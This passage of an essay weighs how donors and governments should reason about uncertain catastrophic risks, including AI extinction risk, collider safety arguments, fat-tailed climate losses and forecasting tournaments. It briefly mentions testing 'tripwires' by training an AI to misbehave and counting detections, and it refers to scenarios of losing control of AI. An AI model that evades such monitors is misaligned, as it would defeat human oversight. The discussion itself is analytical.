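The most useful evidence probably comes from parts of the work that researchers can test now, such as Tallinn's tripwires. A research group could train an existing AI system to misbehave in known ways and count how often the tripwire catches it. A good score would make the estimate of the tripwire's value less rough, though it wouldn't prove that the tripwire would stop a far more capable system. A less rough estimate can be enough to change a donor's decision. In the earlier comparison, the AI donation had an adjusted mean of 44 times the typical charity and lost to a health charity with 100 times. If testing cuts the error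 from two powers of ten to one and leaves the claim unchanged, the AI donation's adjusted mean rises to about 240 times, which is higher than the health charity's.

### Help or harm

Such tests do not address Karnofsky's worry that the work could raise the risk. A reader of the 2010 post had already asked what would happen if a charity trying to protect humanity ended up destroying it. Another replied that a donor doesn't need to be confident, as long as she expects the charity to lower the risk on balance by a meaningful amount.

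That can be a very weak condition. Suppose the billion-dollar programme will either lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage point or raise it by the same amount. The 1,000-dollar donation saves 8 lives in expectation if the programme helps and loses 8 if it harms. The health charity saves a fifth of a life with the same money. The AI donation therefore saves more lives in expectation if the probability that the programme helps exceeds 51.25 per cent.

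Few people can judge such a probability to the nearest percentage point. If the donor can only say that it lies between 45 and 60 per cent, the expected effect of her donation could be anything from losing 0.8 lives to saving 1.6, and she can't use the calculation to decide what to do. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She contrasts it with simple cluelessness. Helping a stranger across the road, for example, changes the traffic, and perhaps who meets whom and which children are born. Those effects could be enormous, but people can reasonably ignore them because there is no reason to expect good ones rather than bad ones.

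AI risk work often fits the complex case. Research that makes AI systems easier to control may prevent a disaster, but it may also make them more profitable and bring the dangerous ones sooner. The grant to OpenAI raises the same difficulty on a large scale, because a donor could argue that the money would make a leading company more careful or that it would help the company speed up the technology. Years later, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* covered whether Karnofsky regretted the grant.

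Greaves's problem also affects the health charity. Saving children's lives changes future population size and economic growth, and nobody can add up the consequences over centuries. A donor who refuses AI risk work because she can't foresee its distant effects should be equally troubled by the distant effects of bed nets. She can still prefer the nets if she gives most weight to the next few years, because there is good evidence that they help in that period. If an AI programme turns out not to reduce the risk, or to increase it, it has no comparable near-term benefit to make up for that.

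## The particle collider and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Under Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment, an impressive estimate shrinks when it is unreliable. But doubt can also raise an estimate. If a scientist calculates that a disaster is almost impossible, any doubt about her calculation is a reason to think the disaster is more likely than she says. The best-known dispute about this is over whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, could destroy the Earth.

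### What the physicists promised

A collider drives particles together at nearly the speed of light, which concentrates a lot of energy in a tiny space. In 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that its collisions could cause a catastrophe. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack, which could turn every atomic nucleus it met into more strange matter. Or it might tip empty space into a lower energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

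The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that black holes at RHIC were not credible and a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. The laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found no reason to delay the collider and did not try to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity.

Their main evidence was that cosmic rays, often at higher energies than any collider reaches, have bombarded the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and both are still there. The comparison isn't perfect, because whatever a cosmic ray creates usually flies off at high speed, while two beams colliding head-on can leave something slow enough to settle in the Earth. One influential analysis was therefore based on strangelets that cosmic rays create in open space, which would slow down and end up inside new stars. Its estimate,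 based on the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, was that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if such collisions destroyed most planets. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated that the risk was at most one in a trillion per year.

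According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), later advances in string theory also undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used to rule out black holes. By the time the LHC was nearly ready, most physicists relied instead on Stephen Hawking's theory that tiny black holes evaporate at once. But two physicists had proposed using colliders to test that theory, and critics asked how anyone could take it for granted if the LHC might be testing it. CERN's own experts replied in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that even if some black holes were stable, those that cosmic rays produce would have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies long ago, and they found no risk.

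No physicist published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of the risk, mentioned a figure of less than 1 in 10^40 at a conference in Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that figure. It also cites a remark the particle physicist Lisa Randall made in another context, that a prediction of low risk means nothing if the assumptions behind it are far less certain than the prediction.

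### The probability that the argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this complaint into a formula. A safety report can only give the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that people need also covers the case where the argument is unsound:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

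Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader sees only a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, she thinks the chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. Her overall estimate adds the one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens to the just under one in a billion chance that it happens although the argument is sound. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

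The correction only matters when the reported probability is very low. Adding one in 100,000 to a risk of one in 100,000 doubles it, but adding it to a risk of 10 per cent raises it only to 10.001 per cent. Doubt also lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone has an argument that AI will kill everyone with 95 per cent probability, but thinks there is a one in five chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. Her overall estimate should be 78 per cent.

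An error could just as well have made the report's figure of one in a billion too high as too low, but correcting the error could raise the figure far more than lower it, because a probability can't fall below zero.

### How often good arguments fail

Whether one in 1,000 is a fair estimate of the chance of a flaw depends on how often careful scientists make mistakes. Ord and colleagues started with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the true error rate should be higher, although physics may be more reliable than medicine.

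They then divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, since each can fail. To gauge how often calculations fail, they used hospital records, in which staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time even though lives depended on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

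The paper's example of a flawed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died as a result. The designers were excellent physicists who knew how much was at stake. The paper's example of a flawed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his physics did not include radioactivity, which no one had discovered yet.

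Small chances of error also add up over a long argument. The strangelet analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the probability given by the analysis.

These records show that the chance of a flaw is far higher than one in a billion, and probably higher than one in 1,000, but they don't show how often a flaw makes a reassuring conclusion false. Most wrong doses presumably do little harm, and a paper with a rounding error usually still has the right answer. The gap Tegmark and Bostrom found was a real flaw in an important safety argument, but after they repaired it, their limit on the risk was lower than the earlier one.

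### The figure nobody knows

The result therefore depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, and Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea how large that chance is. The table holds the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000 and the report's figure at one in a billion, and varies only the unknown chance.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall chance of disaster |
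|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A physicist who finds the idea far-fetched can pick the bottom row and keep the original estimate, while someone who fears any new machine can pick the top one. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a post on LessWrong, suggests choosing by going back to whatever one believed before hearing the argument. If an election model gives one candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and the model is broken, a reader should return to something like 50 per cent. The chance of winning a lottery with a billion players needs no such adjustment, because one in a billion is already the starting point.

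It is hard to say what starting probability of disaster to assign to a collider. Physicists have built many new machines and none has destroyed the world, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, nobody would be here to record a failure. The LHC's safe operation since then doesn't settle the matter either, because survival was almost certain whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million.

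Ord and colleagues tried to get round the problem by working backwards from the risk people would accept. Suppose the public would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought generous, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a further argument, and wanted one before the machine started.

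This puts the burden of proof on the physicists, which is disputable. A physicist could reply that 0.15 per cent is an enormous probability for an event that would require several established theories to fail in a particular way. But refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the judgement, since whoever switches the machine on is acting as if the probability were low enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about risk management in general, using the space shuttle *Challenger* as its example. The engineers who warned NASA before the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When a choice is unavoidable, experts' rough judgements are often all there is to go on.

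Ord and colleagues argued that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. No known mechanism connects pencils with such a catastrophe, they said, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to cause it and the two chances cancel. Black holes and strangelets are different because physicists could describe how a collider might make them.

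Their formula also applies to their paper. Suppose the paper has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in the example is then 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

A better remedy for this kind of doubt is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments in their 2008 study of black holes. Several physical theories imply that small black holes decay at once. If they don't, they would probably keep their electric charge, so the ones that cosmic rays produce would already have stopped inside the Earth. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will last anyway, or they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument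 had an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. In practice they share authors and some of their physics, so the chance of a joint failure is higher, but surely lower than for any one argument alone.

### Weitzman's unknown tail

In the collider formula, doubt adds to the probability of a single disaster. Doubt can also spread probability over ever worse outcomes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, studied how much the world would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. He used 22 published studies, allowed for gases escaping from thawing soils, and estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and his theory is about what such crudeness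 implies.

Suppose losses follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a loss above 5 is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the standard deviation is really 3, that probability rises to about 1 in 200, nearly all of it from the wider curve. Someone who doesn't know how spread out the losses are has to average over narrow and wide curves, and most of the extreme losses come from the wide ones. Statisticians call the result a fat tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it, because very rare events hardly ever show up in the data.

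Weitzman combined this with Daniel Bernoulli's assumption that extra money matters more to people the poorer they are. Let C be consumption in the future as a fraction of today's, and let an extra unit of it be worth C^(-η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, someone reduced to a hundredth of today's consumption values an extra unit 10,000 times as much as someone today does. The value of one sure extra unit in the future is then proportional to the average of C^(-η). If Y is the logarithm of C, this is

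average of e^(-ηY)

When Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, the average value of an extra unit is finite, because the probability of a terrible outcome shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit grows. When people have to estimate the spread from data, Y follows a distribution whose tail shrinks only as a power of Y, while the value of an extra unit, e^(-ηY), grows exponentially as Y falls. That growth eventually outpaces the shrinking of the tail, so the average is infinite. In principle, people should then give up any amount today for one sure extra unit in that future. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

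He did not think that anyone should pay an infinite price, so he kept the figure finite by assuming a level of consumption below which people die. He tied that level to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. He calculated that people who value civilisation at 1,000 times their consumption would give up about 83 per cent of that consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33 per cent if they value civilisation at 100 times their consumption, and 98 per cent at 10,000 times. The result is finite, but it depends on the value people place on civilisation, which no one can measure.

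He concluded that the more speculative the probability of an extreme disaster is, the more reason people have to take it seriously. People commonly do the opposite and set vague risks aside until the science improves. His list of possible disasters other than climate change included strangelets and "runaway computer systems", but he felt these were less pressing than climate change, a judgment he said rested on little more than intuition.

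### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus thought that the theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that humanity could deflect for 10 trillion dollars. Under Weitzman's assumptions about wealth, people should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat the loss of everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

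He also argued that evidence can limit the tail of the distribution. He used Antarctic ice cores, which record temperatures and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years, to put an upper bound of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He then looked at how 188 countries had fared since 1950. Output fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of cases, which is surprisingly often, but the frequency of larger collapses dropped too quickly with size to produce an infinite expected loss at normal levels of risk aversion.

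These objections work well against the infinity but less well against the broader worry. A limit of 12°C still allows a catastrophe. Wars and slumps that hit one country at a time may be weak evidence about a disaster that hits every country at once. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat tails than to the particular theorem.

Nordhaus's most important objection for a donor is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't include policies, so it can't show whether anyone can improve that future. If the worst asteroids would hit whatever people did, they should have no effect on the budget for deflecting asteroids, even if they made the expected loss infinite.

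### Ellsberg's urn and the worst case

Weitzman suggested that his result might make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, because people who maximise expected utility already have reason to fear an unknown tail. But people also dislike unknown odds when they can lose very little. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When a prize depends on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

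No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely, since yellow wins both bets. The two popular bets have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3, as *Ambiguity aversion and the Ellsberg paradox* explains. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

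Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that accounts for this. A person works out the expected value of each option under every set of probabilities she can't rule out, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If the prize is $90, a bet on red is worth $30 in every case and a bet on black is worth $0 in the worst case, so she bets on red. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $60 in every case and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth only $30 in the worst case, so she bets on "black or yellow".

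This kind of caution can favour either spending money on safety or keeping it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 and a programme against it costs 5.

In the first case, the risk is uncertain, somewhere between 1 and 6 per cent, but the programme is known to remove a tenth of it. Without the programme, the expected loss is between 10 and 60. With it, the expected loss plus the programme's cost of 5 is between 14 and 59. The worst case is lower with the programme, so the worst-case rule favours funding it. At the midpoint risk of 3.5 per cent, the programme saves only 3.5, less than it costs, so expected value favours not funding it.

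The uncertainty could instead be about the remedy. Suppose the risk is 6 per cent and the programme removes between none and a fifth of it. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 60. Funding the programme brings the total to between 53 and 65, including its price of 5, so a funder following the rule would refuse. A funder using expected value at the midpoint, where the programme removes a tenth of the risk, would fund it, because it reduces the expected loss by 6 for a price of 5.

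| What is uncertain | Worst case without programme | Worst case with programme | Worst-case rule | Midpoint without programme | Midpoint with programme | Expected value at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger (1% to 6%) | 60 | 59 | Fund | 35 | 36.5 | Refuse |
| The remedy (removes 0 to 1/5) | 60 | 65 | Refuse | 60 | 59 | Fund |

The same attitude to ambiguity therefore leads to opposite decisions. The rule would also require a donor to refuse any programme that might do nothing, even one that cost a penny and would probably save the world, because in the worst case she would suffer the whole catastrophe and have paid for the programme too.

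A milder version of the rule also gives some weight to the best case. In the example with the uncertain remedy, the donor refuses only if the worst case gets more than about 58 per cent of the weight. In the example with the uncertain danger, she funds the programme only if the worst case gets more than 80 per cent. A donor who gives it 70 per cent refuses in both examples. A moderate dislike of ambiguity can thus justify some reluctance to fund AI risk work, if the donor applies it to the programme's effects rather than using it as an excuse, as some players did in the experiments on sharing money.

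### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the remedy

These cases come apart because the benefit of a programme is a product:

lives saved = lives at stake × baseline risk × share of the risk that the programme removes

Suppose a donor has read a convincing argument that the risk of extinction from AI is only one in a million. If a billion-dollar programme would cut that risk by a hundredth, her 1,000 dollars would save about 0.00008 lives in expectation, far less than the fifth of a life it would save through the health charity. But she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the argument is unsound, in which case she would put the risk at 10 per cent. This raises her overall estimate of the risk to about 1 per cent. Her donation to the AI programme would then save 0.8 lives in expectation, so her doubt about the argument makes the programme a better choice than the health charity.

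She then considers the argument that the programme would remove a hundredth of the risk. She gives it a one in ten chance of being sound and thinks the money achieves nothing if it is unsound. Her donation now saves an expected 0.08 lives, so the health charity is again the better choice. Accounting for model uncertainty first multiplied her estimate of the donation's value by about 10,000 and then divided it by 10.

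How doubt changes her estimates depends on where she starts. It raises a very low estimate of the danger and lowers a very high one, and doubt about an argument that nothing can be done would make a remedy look better. The probability of a disaster can't be less than zero, so allowing for error in a tiny estimate mostly raises it. But a programme can do harm if it speeds up a dangerous technology, so allowing for error in a small estimate of its benefit could raise or lower it.

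The vagueness of the danger is therefore usually the wrong reason to decline to fund AI risk work. If nobody knows enough to predict what advanced AI will do, nobody can be sure it is safe, and a confident estimate of very low risk is especially hard to justify. A much better reason is that the remedy is unclear. If nobody knows how a catastrophe would happen, it is hard to say which research would prevent it, and a donor can reasonably doubt that her money would fund the right kind.

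The collider dispute was simpler in this respect. Leaving the LHC switched off was certain to prevent any disaster it might cause, so only the danger was in doubt. A company deciding whether to build a more powerful AI system is in a similar position, at least with its own system, though a rival may build one anyway. A donor with 1,000 dollars has no remedy that is certain to work, so the effect of the donation is also in doubt.

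## The case against using AI extinction forecasts in policy

A donor can adjust a probability to account for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, but she needs a probability to start from. Some critics deny that anyone has a usable probability of extinction by AI. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that no forecaster can give a sceptic a good reason to accept one figure over another, so governments should not base policy on any of them.

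### No similar cases and no theory

Most risk estimates come from counting similar cases. A car insurer looks up how often drivers of the same age in the same city have had accidents. Forecasters call this group a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing one always takes some judgement, and that the choice gets harder as events become more unusual. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data used, but that is accurate enough to sell insurance.

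To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. A reader commenting on their essay suggested encounters between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. But this comparison only helps once AI is smarter than people and separate from them, and the reader admitted that someone would still have to predict when that would happen.

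A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some researchers assume that an AI as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this is much less certain than any assumption in the asteroid model, and it can't be used to estimate the chance that people would lose control of such an AI.

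That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

### Checking a forecaster's record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which often leads people to trust judgements they can't inspect, doesn't justify trusting forecasts of extinction. Someone who has called many elections correctly isn't therefore credible when predicting that aliens will land next year, because the two subjects have too little in common. Policymakers can't wait until 2100 to check a forecast about this century, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be alive to confirm that the forecast was right.

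They also argue that ordinary forecasting scores barely penalise people who overestimate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, but G never reports less than 1 per cent. F is better, but it would take around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95 per cent sure of seeing this in their logarithmic scores, which use the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take around a trillion.

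These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, most of them not rare, and luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference between F and G. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. A simpler test needs far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If she were right, at least one of them would happen with 95 per cent probability. When none does, she has good reason to lower her estimates. So a habit of overestimating rare events can be detected, but only with a reference class of a few hundred comparable events, which extinction by AI doesn't have.

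The two also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think anyone with a vague belief should report the high end of her range. However, they concede in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 2 per cent and to one in a million does best by saying 1 per cent. An expected-value calculation needs that mean, though it may look inflated to someone who thinks the lower figure is just as likely.

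### Reasons that a government can defend

A forecaster might have good reasons for her estimate but be unable to explain them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters a great deal when a government uses the estimate to restrict people. They hold that a liberal state should not limit anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, it owes those companies and their users a better reason than an estimate the forecaster can't explain.

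This objection is about state power, and the essay accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A donor who spends her own money restricts nobody and needs no public justification. She can still object that the forecasts are unreliable, but the argument about legitimacy doesn't apply to her.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia, also warns that restrictions could raise the risk. It criticises "nonproliferation", meaning policies that confine powerful AI to a few organisations. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, a single flaw exposes all of them. Outside researchers lose the access they need to study safety. And if someone leaks or steals a model, a society that relied on restricting access has few other defences.

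They want governments to build resilience instead, the ability to withstand shocks and limit damage. Their examples include early warning systems, incident reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They expect most of these measures to help whatever AI turns out to be like. They also favour competition and openly available models, although they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That fits poorly with their principle that a policy should do no harm if its main assumptions are wrong. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, which helps only if the warning comes early enough.

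Kapoor and Narayanan refine the position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

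Critics also say that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access by little. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions to stop criminals, who can wait a few months. It is weaker when the concern is that a company will lose control of its own most advanced system, because that danger begins before anyone has copied the system.

### The decision that remains

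Several readers thought the uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. One asked how the essay can confidently claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Another wrote that any choice of priorities reflects a judgment about likelihood, even when people insist they are uncertain.

Suppose a restriction would cost Americans 100 billion dollars and remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 340 million of them. At 12 million dollars per life, the restriction is worth the cost if that risk is more than about one in 4,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower, even if it never states an estimate.

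A government might also refuse a restriction because it would violate people's rights, which implies no particular probability of extinction. Or it might refuse because it expects the restriction to make AI more dangerous, but that is also a forecast with no reference class or track record. Narayanan and Kapoor support it with plausible stories about leaks and concentrated power, much as people who fear AI support theirs with plausible stories about takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. That may be right as a political principle, but it doesn't make their forecast more accurate.

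Another reader doubted that AI has a well-defined baseline risk. Astronomers can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit if nobody intervenes, and then ask what deflecting it would change. "Nobody intervenes" is much harder to define for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them sell. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but that goes too far, because a government can compare two specific policies without an agreed baseline.

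### A defence of writing numbers down

A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied to the essay that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, in phrases such as "no chance" that everyone interprets differently. Numbers also show how opinions change. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while some newspapers were still predicting that no invasion would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports forecasting wars a few months ahead, where forecasters can study past wars and soon learn whether they were right, but it gives less support to forecasts of extinction.

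The reply also describes a hypothetical sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. She gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her extinction estimate to one in 1,000. Her numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of the attack and a one in 1,000 chance of extinction after it already give a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times her original estimate. The slip supports using numbers, because nobody could have caught it if she had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that an attack would worry her.

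People can interpret the same probability differently, though. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They would have used the word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

The reply advises policymakers to decide how much risk they will accept, then look for the events that would come before a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) takes a similar approach to risk tolerance. It reports that most of the American national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. People can answer such a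 question without stating a probability, but they still need a rough estimate of the risk to compare with what they would tolerate.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of extinction risk can differ by far more than estimates of most other quantities. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in 10. He points out that guesses about most quantities have natural limits. Someone who doesn't know Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than 10,000 and less than 20 billion. A small probability has no such lower limit, so a bad guess can be wrong by a factor of a million.

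Even a large dataset may not produce a reliable extinction forecast. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the death tolls follow a simple curve. Titotal extended the curve to an attack that kills everyone and got a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. He advises against taking this estimate seriously, because a slight bend in the curve would make it 1,000 times smaller.

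The wording of the question can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it first gave them examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. If the billion-dollar programme removes a hundredth of the risk, the first answer implies that a 1,000-dollar donation saves 1.6 lives in expectation, and the second that it saves less than three millionths of a life. The health charity's fifth of a life lies between them, so which donation looks better depends on how the question is asked.

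Breaking a forecast into steps can introduce errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50 per cent chance at each, which gives a combined chance of about 1.6 per cent. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also more likely to survive the later ones. Chains of reasoning about AI can go wrong in the same way. For example, if companies fail to control one powerful system, that may be a sign they will fail to control the next.

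People who try to be modest about what they know can also overestimate a risk. Titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5 per cent, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. This is a useful warning for the readers who said that uncertainty could mean the risk is higher as well as lower, since ignorance about AI doesn't automatically justify an estimate of 5 per cent.

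Titotal also suspects that people copy each other's extinction estimates. Once a respected thinker says 5 per cent, others move towards it, and the resulting agreement looks like independent evidence. He concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than inform them.

### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to get past such problems was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, including experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", named for their accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

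The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more. For a catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13 per cent for superforecasters and 12 per cent for AI experts. Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds and the gap hardly narrowed.

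Some of the gap may reflect who took part. Forty-two per cent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that anyone who insisted on using these numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters make better predictions than subject experts.

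The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical member of each did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

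Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
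| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Taken alone, each of these four results should lead someone who had trusted both groups equally to favour the experts' view of AI progress by only between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they would raise the odds to about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are far from independent, because all four reflect language models improving faster than expected. Forecasters can also overestimate progress, as both groups did by a wide margin for clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

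### The newest estimates

The institute now runs a regular survey of AI experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In that survey, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so picking the right expert would still leave a wide range.

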